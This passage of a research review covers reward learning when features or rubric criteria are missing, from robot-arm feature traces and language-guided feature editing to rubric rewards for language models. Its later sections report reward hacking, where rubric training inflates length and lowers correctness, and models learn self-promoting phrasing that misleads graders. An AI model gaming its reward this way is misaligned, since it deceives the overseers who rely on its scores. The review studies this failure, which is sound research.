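The tests that started from an empty feature set used rewards with one, two or three features. For the hardest reward, the robot received up to ten traces for each feature and three demonstrations, or about 1,100 states. The deep network received up to 30 demonstrations, or about 1,900 states.

When the reward depended only on the table feature, deep inverse reinforcement learning eventually found a good reward, and paths planned with it were just as good. It fell behind when the reward combined several features. It learned roughly where the laptop and the person were, but not how to weigh one against the other.

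The evidence that feature traces improve behavior is weaker than the evidence that they make the learned reward more accurate. Across all three tasks, the paths planned with the two methods did not differ significantly in true reward. Bobu and colleagues then dropped the one-feature task and found a significant advantage for feature traces (F(1,397) = 5.75). They report p = 0.0097, but this F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. They also chose this test after seeing the first result, so the test deserves less weight than the others.

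When novices had taught all the features, the advantage in reward accuracy disappeared too. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this was because distances are hard to judge on a flat screen, and they expect better results with a real arm. They may be right, but nobody has tested this. Another likely reason is that errors add up, since a robot with one poor feature among several good ones still has a mostly sound reward, but a robot with three poor features has nothing reliable to fit its weights to.

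A robot should therefore check a new feature before using it. Bobu and colleagues propose recomputing the confidence for the person's original push, or showing the person a picture of the feature or the behavior it leads to. Recomputing the confidence can catch a feature that doesn't explain the push, but not one that explains it for the wrong reason.

### What the person has to know and be able to show

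The method assumes that the person knows which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just pushed the robot must know what they were trying to correct. This is reasonable when the missing feature involves a laptop. But in the user study, the researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them a picture of each one beforehand, so whether people can identify a feature themselves and then teach it remains untested. Some preferences are also too abstract to teach this way. A person may want the robot to move in a way that feels comfortable without knowing which movement would gradually lower comfort. Similarity questions avoid this difficulty.

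The person also has to isolate the feature. Traces in many directions help, because other quantities then rise in some traces and fall in others. For example, moving away from the laptop brings the hand closer to the table's edge on one side and farther from it on the other. But if a cup always stands next to the laptop, every trace leads away from both. The scene edits of Ngui and colleagues are meant to resolve this ambiguity, but the original feature-trace network cannot learn from them because its input contains too little information about the scene.

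Some features do not decrease steadily along any convenient path. A strict limit, such as a line the arm must never cross, jumps from one value to another, so a gradual movement shows it poorly. Informative traces are also harder to think of for slowing down near objects than for keeping away from them. Because a trace starts where the feature is strongest, the person may have to put the robot where it should never be, for instance with a full cup above a laptop or a knife close to someone's body. Ngui and colleagues built their headset system partly to remove this danger.

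Finally, the raw state has to contain whatever the feature depends on. Bobu and colleagues assumed that the robot had the position of every object, which in a home would require a vision system. But positions are not always enough. Ngui and colleagues tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot carries an open cup. The original method learned the same feature for open and closed cups, and more traces could not have helped, because its input did not distinguish them.

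To teach such conditions, Ngui and colleagues gave the network labels for each object's type and properties. They also recorded "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant, while the robot carried a closed cup. With both changes, two of their three models had almost no error for the closed cup. But someone had to decide beforehand that the robot should record whether a cup is open, and the person teaching it had to record a second set of traces to express a condition that can be stated in a few words.

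## Adding and editing features through language

A person who says "Don't carry open cups over my laptop" gives the object, the condition and the direction of the preference in seven words. A push provides none of these directly. The scene edits of Ngui and colleagues can show that the laptop matters, but not whether it matters because it is electronic, fragile or expensive. The robot needs that reason to decide what to do when a phone lies there instead. People often give the reason unprompted, as in "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

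Words are less useful for quantities. The remark about spilling doesn't tell the robot how many centimeters to keep away or how long a detour is acceptable. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* therefore uses remarks to decide which features are on the list and demonstrations to set their weights. If F is the robot's feature list and F* is the person's, then

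P(F* | F, remark) ∝ P(remark | F*, F) P(F* | F)

The paper treats every feature list F* as equally likely before the remark and assumes that the remark carries no information about the weights. A language model then proposes a likely F* directly, so the robot gets a new list but no measure of confidence in it.

### Explaining the difference between two paths

A language model can help even if the person only gives demonstrations. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use its general knowledge to guess what a demonstration was about. Their method, ALGAE, works in a loop:

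1. Fit weights to the current features with the maximum-entropy method and plan the best path.
2. Compare this path with the demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
3. Otherwise, give a language model both paths, a description of the task and the scene, and the names of the known features. Ask it for one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
4. Ask the model for code that computes this feature from the raw state.
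5. Add the feature to the list and return to step 1.

This is close to the boosting method of Ratliff and colleagues, with a language model in place of the decision tree. Unlike a tree, a language model tends to produce explanations that make sense to people, so it is more likely to pick distance from the laptop than the curvature of the path.

The prompts made this choice easier. The robot arm prompt described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and gave positions for only two objects, a person and a laptop. A real kitchen would have many more candidates.

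Step 2 is the weak point because Peng and colleagues measured closeness using the true features, which a robot with a missing feature doesn't have. The experiments therefore show that a language model can often name a missing feature once it is established that something is missing, but not that the robot can detect this by itself. They suggest that, in real use, a person would ideally judge whether the robot's behavior is right.

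ALGAE's normalized reward was between 0.99 and 1.00 in small grid worlds where an agent had to avoid a stove or lava, or reach water. The harder test used a simulated seven-joint arm with 97 numbers per state. Each cell in the table gives the score for a new goal, then the score for objects in new places.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists features in one go | Model writes the whole reward | Reward from raw states |
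|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.37, 0.31 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.73, 0.67 | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.35, 0.31 |
| Distance to person | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.53 | 0.39, 0.44 |

A reward learned from raw states was hardly better than chance, since randomly chosen paths scored between 0.34 and 0.39. For distance to a person, ALGAE did no better than a model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration, although Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE beat the alternatives on every feature.

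When both the laptop feature and the cup's angle were missing, the reward improved from one round to the next. ALGAE also worked on a legged robot with an arm, which learned each task, such as how high to hold a watering can above a pot, from three demonstrations. ALGAE's lead over prompting alone was larger on the robot than in simulation. The room contained an apple, a towel and a textbook, and with prompting alone, the language model had no demonstration to explain and wrote features for objects that didn't matter.

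### Three edits for each remark

If the person comments on the robot's behavior, the language model can infer the feature from the comment as well as the motion. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing*, makes up to three edits in response to each comment.

**ADD** prompts the language model to judge whether the current features already cover the remark. The prompt points out that the robot's reward can use only the feature values, not the remark. If the features are sufficient, the model responds that no new one is needed. Otherwise, it names a new feature and writes the code for it in response to a second query.

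GENERALIZE has the model state the purpose behind the remark in at most two sentences, then check whether any feature is too narrow for that purpose. The model may use only properties listed in the scene description, which describes the laptop as "rectangular, metal, electronic" and the phone as "lightweight, metal, electronic". Both objects are labeled "metal" and "electronic", and only the purpose, preventing spill damage, favors "electronic". The model then rewrites the laptop feature to cover every electronic object.

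**MASK** checks the features one at a time and drops any that aren't needed to compute the robot's reward. The researchers found that asking about each feature separately gave more consistent answers than asking about the whole list at once.

Suppose a robot in a kitchen has features for its distance to the goal and to the fridge, and a person says "Don't burn yourself on the stove." ADD creates a stove feature, GENERALIZE widens it to all heat sources, including the kettle, and MASK removes the fridge feature. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no stove feature to widen. If MASK ran before the other two, it would not check the stove feature. The robot could use another order only if it repeated the edits.

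### Results in seven scenarios

The researchers first tested FLEX in a 9-by-9 grid with one scenario for every combination of edits. After each remark, the robot fitted its weights to simulated expert demonstrations. The table gives the average normalized reward for FLEX and three alternatives: a method that writes a long list of features and then masks it, a single prompt that rewrites the whole list, and ALGAE.

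| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Long list, then mask | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

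ALGAE and the masking method were bound to do poorly in some of these scenarios, because neither can make all the edits that the scenarios were designed to require. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it can make any edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 with no clear pattern, which is good evidence for breaking the task into steps.

It is also unclear whether ALGAE was given the person's remark. The main text describes it as using the remark, but the appendix reports that its prompts exactly follow the original ones, which have no place for a remark.

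The researchers also tested each edit alone in 105 trials. ADD made the wrong edit in 9 of them, GENERALIZE in 6 and MASK in 4. If these errors were independent, at least one of the three edits would go wrong for 17% of remarks, and only 39% of five-remark sequences would be error-free. The high scores for the full method suggest that many errors do little harm or that a later edit repairs them. For example, MASK can remove a feature that ADD should not have created. All of these tests used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

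### A correct path with the wrong features

A robot in a home would receive remarks over weeks, while objects come and go. To imitate this, the researchers designed sequences of five remarks for a simulated arm that carries coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. The coffee sequence shows how a robot can behave correctly while a feature is missing:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person wrongly thinks that it matters and says "Go near the bowl."
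2. A laptop appears, and the person says "Don't spill on my laptop."
3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. The person says "Wait, ignore the bowl now."
4. A phone lies against the laptop. A robot that only avoids the laptop also avoids the phone, and the person is satisfied.
5. Someone takes the laptop away. The robot carries coffee over the phone unless it has learned to avoid electronics in general.

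In stage 4, neither the robot's behavior nor the person's reaction reveals the problem. FLEX reached the true reward after one or two remarks and scored well in all five stages, so it probably widened the laptop feature to cover electronics before the phone was left on its own. The other methods needed more remarks, then got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own remarks. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method on three different tasks, one per method. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the alternatives made a real arm move erratically. Participants rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated FLEX significantly higher than the masking method only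 for understanding (p = 0.031). They did not rate FLEX significantly easier to use than either of the other methods.

The researchers later combined the participants' remarks with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. So the method can handle ordinary phrasing. However, participants saw the desired path next to the robot's path, and the researchers had chosen the preferences, which were all common sense, such as keeping a candle away from tissues. A language model is most likely to guess the purpose of a remark correctly in such cases.

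### New objects and irrelevant measurements

GENERALIZE rewrites a feature so that it covers more objects. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the features and the reward alone and translate the scene instead. A language model compares demonstrations with ordinary paths in the same scenes and summarizes the purpose, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the model judges whether it serves that purpose. If so, the robot treats the object as the one from training, and otherwise as a distraction:

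R_new(τ) = R(f(τ))

Here f replaces each object in the trajectory τ with its counterpart from training, so a robot that learned to pack a paintbrush will also pack molding clay. Matching objects by appearance would have favored a dish scrubber, and matching them by name would have favored a toothbrush.

In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT predicted which of two trajectories a simulated person would prefer. It did about 20% better than the next best method in the two harder tasks and 7% better in the other two. But the result depends on how broad a purpose the model generates. The purpose "set aside painting supplies", for example, fits the same paintbrush but excludes the clay. Amin and colleagues report that this breadth varies unpredictably between models, and their robot can't yet decline to answer when it is unsure.

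MASK also has a counterpart for rewards learned from raw states. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe a scene with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the robot's hand, a laptop and a person. A language model reads an instruction and sets m_j = 1 for each number that matters and m_j = 0 for the rest. Training then adds a penalty whenever the reward r depends on a number that supposedly doesn't matter:

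penalty = λ Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The simpler approach is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the model wrongly excludes the laptop's position, the reward can never depend on it, so the mask creates a missing feature. With the penalty, demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from a language model, while the penalty worked with both. On average, a reward network that used instructions without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

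The same selection might help with feature traces, because a short remark could tell the robot which measurements the new feature depends on.

People often leave out the word that the mask depends on. Hwang and colleagues tested instructions such as "Stay away", without an object, and "Table", without a relation. A language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and filled in the gap correctly 76.4% of the time. Filling in the gaps raised the share of selected numbers that mattered from 53% to 71%, but slightly lowered the share of relevant numbers that were selected, from 91% to 88%. The rewards were trained on the most accurate of five rounds of answers, so a robot that asked the language model only once would usually do somewhat worse.

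### Listing features before deployment

All of these methods start from the robot's or the person's behavior. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, try to complete the feature list before either has acted. One language model plays a stakeholder, and another plays a facilitator who interviews it. The interview follows a fixed plan of collecting objectives that people might have, keeping those that can be measured with the available data, and writing code for each.

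The weights come from comparisons between imagined outcomes. Each outcome is a list of feature totals drawn from a plausible range. For a pandemic policy, one question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The two options in each question differ in at most two features to make it easier to answer.

The researchers tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway traffic. They measured how well the learned reward ranked real trajectories, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For two goals in the insulin task, the designed features scored 0.74 and 0.71, while the 96 raw measurements scored 0.44 and 0.07. The absolute scores are probably too high, because the researchers labeled the imagined outcomes with a function they had fitted to the same trajectories on which they later tested the reward.

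A second experiment avoided this problem by having a language model answer the comparisons from a written description of the goals. For the first insulin goal, this method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a model that wrote the whole reward from the same description. For one traffic goal it did worse, falling from 0.27 to about zero. Overall, the results suggest that language models are better at proposing features than at setting weights.

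For a household robot, such an interview could supply the features that most people would want, but not those that matter only to its owner. No people took part in the study. Objectives that the sensors can't measure also drop out during the interview, though a designer who reads the transcript would know about the gap. Like other comparisons over listed features, these comparisons can't reveal a feature that the interview missed.

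### Judged sufficiency and statistical confidence

ADD and the confidence estimate β̂ both test whether the known features explain what the person wants. Computing β̂ requires a push, a search for the smallest equivalent push, and labeled examples for calibration, but it works even if the features are unreadable neural networks. The language model in ADD requires a remark and features with meaningful names. It doesn't need calibration data, but it returns only yes or no. ADD could get a graded answer by repeating the question to the model, as *Asking Smarter Questions* does for relevance.

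| Situation | β̂ | Language model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A listed feature changes along with the missing one | High, so the robot misses the gap | Finds the gap if the remark names the feature |
| The person pushes clumsily | Low, so the robot raises a false alarm | Unaffected |
| The person only says "Careful!" | Unaffected | Has to guess |
| A listed feature has the right name but faulty code | Often low | Judges the list sufficient |
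| The phone lies against the laptop | High | Judges the list sufficient if the remark mentions only the laptop |

The faulty code goes unnoticed because ADD receives the feature names but not their values. If the list contains "distance_to_laptop", the model will probably treat a remark about the laptop as covered, even if the code measures the distance to an empty spot on the table. This is the reverse of the error that Lourenço and colleagues studied, in which β̂ makes a misplaced laptop feature look like a missing one.

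The two tests therefore complement each other. If β̂ is low and the language model finds the list sufficient, the robot should check the code and the push for errors before adding a feature. If β̂ is high but the remark mentions something that isn't on the list, the robot is probably attributing the push to a known feature instead of the missing one. Neither the work on β̂ nor the work on FLEX ran both tests on the same corrections, so it is unclear how often the tests would disagree.

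A robot that names the features itself, as in the method of Merker and colleagues, doesn't have to understand free-form speech, but it can only name features on its list.

### Remarks about how much a feature matters

FLEX assumes that remarks concern only which features to include, but people also comment on how much a feature should matter. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop" and the feature list already has a laptop feature, the list doesn't need to change. FLEX then ignores the rest of the message, and the robot will do the same thing again unless the person gives a new demonstration.

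Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, handle the opposite case, in which the features are fixed and a remark accompanies a physical correction. A language model picks out the features that the remark concerns, proposes a change m_i in the weight of each, and states how confident it is. The robot converts low confidence into a large variance v_i. In the notation of the correction rule, the update is

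θ_i′ = θ_i + α_i (v_i ΔΦ_i + m_i) / (v_i + α_i)

where ΔΦ_i is the change in the feature caused by the push. The step size α_i is large for features that the remark concerns and close to zero for the others. If the model is very unsure, v_i is huge and the update becomes α_i ΔΦ_i, the ordinary rule. If it is certain, v_i is zero and the weight changes by m_i, whatever the push did.

Suppose the push raises clearance from the laptop by 0.4, the step size is 0.5, and the language model proposes raising the clearance weight by 0.6. The push alone would raise the weight by 0.2. Combining the two raises it by 0.53 when v = 0.1 and by 0.22 when v = 10. If the push also moved the arm 0.4 closer to the table, which the remark didn't mention, a step size of 0.005 would limit the change in the table feature's weight to 0.002 or less.

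In simulations, the remarks alone worked about as well as remarks and corrections together, because the simulated people named the features directly. Fifteen non-experts then used a steering wheel and their voice to teach a simulated car. They said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the features. For them, combining speech and steering led to smaller errors than speech alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). The combined method also handled a case where someone said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle.

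Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's confidence is reasonably accurate, and acknowledge that they haven't tested this formally. Their method also can't add a feature. If someone says "Keep it away from me" and the robot has no feature for distance to people, the language model has to pick another feature or none. A robot could first use ADD to complete the feature list and then use their update to set the weights, which would remove the main limitation of each method.

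### Personal preferences and preferences without words

Language models are good at predicting what most people want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* reports that they fail when preferences are personal or counterintuitive, and Peng and colleagues note the same limit for ALGAE. The problem is more serious there because ALGAE relies on the language model to infer the feature from the motion. If someone carries coffee around an old notebook and the path also avoids a laptop, ALGAE will probably attribute the detour to the laptop.

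With FLEX, the person can say that the notebook matters, and ADD will create the feature. The next edit, GENERALIZE, can only choose among the listed properties. The notebook may matter because it is borrowed, but if that isn't a listed property, GENERALIZE might widen the feature to everything made of paper, and the robot would take pointless detours around newspapers. The person could correct this with another remark, but only if they notice the detours and work out what caused them. It would be easier to show them the new feature's name before the robot uses it.

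Preferences that are too abstract for feature traces, such as a wish for calm movement, can be just as hard to put into words. FLEX predicts similar trouble with fast movements and soft objects, but tested only slow handling of rigid ones. A language model will write code for "calmness" if asked, but the formula will be a guess. Similarity questions suit such preferences better.

Even when a feature is easy to name, the name does not specify exactly how to compute it. The example code in the FLEX prompts counts an object as close within 40 cm, a threshold no user chose. In a feature trace, the person shows this distance by where they stop. A remark could therefore identify the feature, and a few traces could then adjust its range.

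### Feature code that runs but measures the wrong thing

The sample functions that the language model was given to imitate show how reasonable code can go wrong. For the arm, the sample averages the cup's closeness to every matching object. When the cup is 10 cm from a laptop, its closeness is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If three more devices lie at the far end of the table, the electronics feature falls to 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, although the cup is just as close to the laptop. A robot that learned its weights with one device on the table now takes only a quarter of the penalty for passing over the laptop, and may well go straight across. Summing instead of averaging would avoid this.

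Feature names can also mislead. The sample function "distance_to_book" for the arm returns a higher value when the hand is closer to the book, while the corresponding function for the grid world returns a higher value when the agent is farther away. The robot's behavior doesn't suffer, because fitting the weights to demonstrations gives each weight the right sign. But a designer who reads that "distance_to_book" has a weight of −0.8 would conclude that the arm stays near books, when it avoids them. A language model that proposes weight changes from the names alone could make the same mistake and change the weight in the wrong direction.

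A single feature trace would show that the name is misleading, since the feature should fall as the hand moves away from an object if it measures closeness, and rise if it measures distance. The trace would not show the averaging, because dividing all the values by four doesn't change their order. To find that error, someone has to compute the feature for the same motion in scenes with different numbers of devices.

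## Missing criteria in rewards for language models

Developers also train language models with rewards built from lists. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, and a second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compute the reward as

R = Σ θ_k φ_k / (sum of the positive θ_k)

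where φ_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. This is the linear reward of the robot arm, with criteria as features. Training then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, gets the same full marks as one that adds that the product dissolves slightly in acid, which is irrelevant.

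### Lost qualities and misplaced credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that training on a rubric can worsen qualities the rubric neglects. They trained a small model on medical questions with an accurate grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original model. These judges picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but picked the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

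About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Each extra fact could raise the score while making the answer longer, so the result fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about ignored attributes that compete with rewarded ones. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, though, and all the judges were language models.

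If developers fit the weights to people's choices instead of setting them by hand, a listed criterion can receive weight that should go to a missing one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a likely case in a dataset called Community Alignment. Answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that the raters disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A model trained on these choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

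### A fixed list with fitted weights

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) present an early version of this approach in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They chose 13 criteria by hand, such as factuality and readability, and also used the answer's length. They had a language model score every answer on each criterion, then fit the weights with a logistic regression on the score differences. This regression is the Boltzmann model for comparisons with β = 1.

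To test the reward, they had a small model write 16 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Another language model, Claude 2, compared this answer with one chosen at random from the 16. On one dataset, the picked answer won 74% of the time, compared with 59% for answers picked by a conventional reward network built on the same scoring model. On the other, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

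In this version, the criterion "fail-to-consider-context" had the largest weight, +0.42. In examples scored by a different model, the better answers also had higher values on this criterion, so a higher value seems to mean the opposite of what the name suggests, as with the robot feature "distance_to_book". Go and colleagues left discovering new criteria to future work.

### New criteria from pairs of answers

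Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training. For each question, their method works as follows:

1. The current model and a control model each write eight answers. The control is either the original model or the model from the previous training step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, receives one answer from each, along with the existing rubric, and lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
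3. It turns these differences into new criteria and gives each a positive weight.
4. After all eight pairs, it merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. These join the rubric before the model is updated.

Comparing answers in this way can reveal habits that emerge only during training. For example, some models learn to call their own advice "the most relevant", which can lead the grader to score it too highly. But nobody asks people which answer they prefer. The same language model identifies missing criteria and judges whether they are desirable, and the criteria go into training with no further check except the merging of duplicates.

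The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers Qwen's answers to reference answers, and GPQA-Diamond is a test of difficult science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
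| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (original model as control) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (previous step as control) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria from pairs of answers worked better than criteria from single answers on every test here. They raised the AlpacaEval win rate by about 8 or 9 points, but the length-adjusted rate by only 2 to 4. Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points and left the length-adjusted rate unchanged, which suggests that most of that gain came from longer answers.

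Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, and the listed weights are correct. The error in the training gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, is then at most

G × Σ |θ_k|, summed over the unlisted criteria

where G is the root-mean-square length of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Like the teaching risk of Haug and colleagues, this limit grows with the weights that the list leaves out. Adding a criterion lowers it only if people really care about that criterion. If o3-mini gives a weight of 0.5 to something nobody values, the sum goes up by 0.5.

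### New criteria from people's choices

Movva and colleagues start from existing human comparisons of answers, without a predefined list of criteria. They convert the two answers in each comparison to numerical vectors and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active for any pair. They then use a language model to describe what five pairs with high values of a feature have in common.

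The researchers then test the description by having another language model use it to label 300 new pairs. They keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how the feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward network's predictive gain over chance. In one dataset that included people's written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

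The method also revealed a preference that developers might not want. In LMArena, where users vote on answers from competing models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward network trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, and did about as well as before on other tests.

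As with robot trajectories, the method can find a missing quality only if the two options differ on it in some comparisons. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, the comparisons contain no information about politeness. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the vectors are unlikely to encode correctness. The method therefore probably can't identify accuracy as a missing criterion.

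Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, instead use a language model to generate reasons for choosing each option in a pair, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) similarly uses a language model to list differences, then groups them. Both methods derive the features from the language model's output rather than from people's choices.

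Wojtowicz and colleagues then show people what the system inferred from each of their choices and let them remove or change these inferences. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), a reward restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random dimensions, and people's edits improved the predictions further. But people could edit only the dimensions they were shown. If the language model had missed one, the restriction would have removed it from the reward.

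### Checking a proposed criterion

A simple way to test a new criterion is to check whether people usually choose the answer that scores higher on it. *PReMISE* (2026) keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher in a large enough share of pairs. This removes a criterion such as length if the answers in many pairs differ on it but people choose the higher-scoring one only about half the time.

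The check can also reject a criterion people value. Suppose raters like both accuracy and brevity, with regression slopes of 0.6 and 0.3, but the briefer answer is less accurate in 75% of pairs. The slope of accuracy on brevity is then 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. A regression on brevity alone gives a slope of 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0, by the formula for omitted-variable bias, so raters prefer the briefer answer exactly half the time and the check drops brevity. A regression on both criteria would recover brevity's slope of 0.3.

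*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) edits the answers instead. In its example, the rubric requires the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the proposed criterion is that the answer check the options in two separate steps. Editing a good answer to violate this criterion removes its whole justification, and a language model judge prefers the original, which seems to support the criterion. The method then takes another answer that justifies its choice in one step and splits the justification in two. The judge does not rate the result higher, so the method rejects the criterion. Like the scene edits of Ngui and colleagues, the second edit separates two things that changed together, in this case including a justification and splitting it into steps. However, the test measures the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

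### Signs that a list is incomplete

A developer can also test the list of criteria itself. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) treats each of a rater's choices as a constraint that rules out some weightings of the criteria. If no weighting satisfies all the constraints, a weighted sum of the criteria can't explain all of the rater's choices.

Suppose the criteria are accuracy and brevity. A rater first picks an answer that is one point more accurate and one point less brief than the other, which requires θ_accuracy > θ_brevity. The rater then picks an answer that is one point less accurate and one point briefer, which requires the opposite. A missing criterion such as tone could explain both choices, but so could one careless answer. Either could also explain a low β̂. Like the ten-order test of Milli and colleagues, this consistency test weakens as the list of criteria grows.

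With more data, a developer can compare the list of criteria with a network that reads the full text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) makes this comparison for 42 tasks, such as predicting which stories Reddit readers would vote for. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC for the stories from 0.607 to 0.665. The network reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after correction for irrelevant cues.

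They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria would add:

value still to be found ≤ last gain × μ / (1 − μ)

where μ is the share of criteria proposed in the last round that are new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.001. The estimate assumes that the search finds valuable criteria first, so one rare but important criterion could break it. For the stories, the projected limit was 0.668, far below the network's score.

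Much of what the list misses may therefore be hard to put into words. Two people read texts that the network rated much higher than the criteria did. They often noticed novelty, clear writing or a twist, but found these qualities hard to describe further.

### How the problem differs from the robot's

A robot may get ten pushes from one person, whereas language model developers often have thousands of comparisons from many people. Having that much data makes it practical to search for criteria without asking anyone to teach them, but more comparisons of the same kind don't correct credit given to the wrong criterion. Pooling comparisons from many people also hides differences between those people. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists.

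New criteria are also easier to add, because a grader needs only a sentence, while a robot needs feature traces or code to measure a new feature. But the grader may apply that sentence badly, much as a robot may compute a listed feature incorrectly, and adding more criteria would not fix such errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, they checked the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With the accurate grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

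### Tests that remove a known criterion

The most direct way to test a discovery method would be to delete a criterion that raters are known to value, then measure whether the method detects from their comparisons that a criterion is missing. A literature search up to December 2026 found no such test for language models, though several studies come close.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, one of which was deleting criteria. They computed 17 measures of each rubric, such as how many criteria simulated experts considered essential. A classifier using the changes in these measures identified the type of damage correctly 75.0% of the time. A language model given only the task and the rubric was correct 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics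 as sound.

The classifier compared each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer would not have. Deleting criteria mainly changed how many there were, and a developer could not detect that change without knowing the original count. The study also used no human preferences between answers.

Spangher and colleagues also removed criteria, but they did so to measure how much worse the reduced lists performed. The more predictive accuracy a reduced list lost, the more its top choices diverged from people's. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a 2025 paper by Findeis and colleagues, tests whether a language model can recover the known principles behind artificial feedback, but it starts without a list, so there are no missing criteria to detect.

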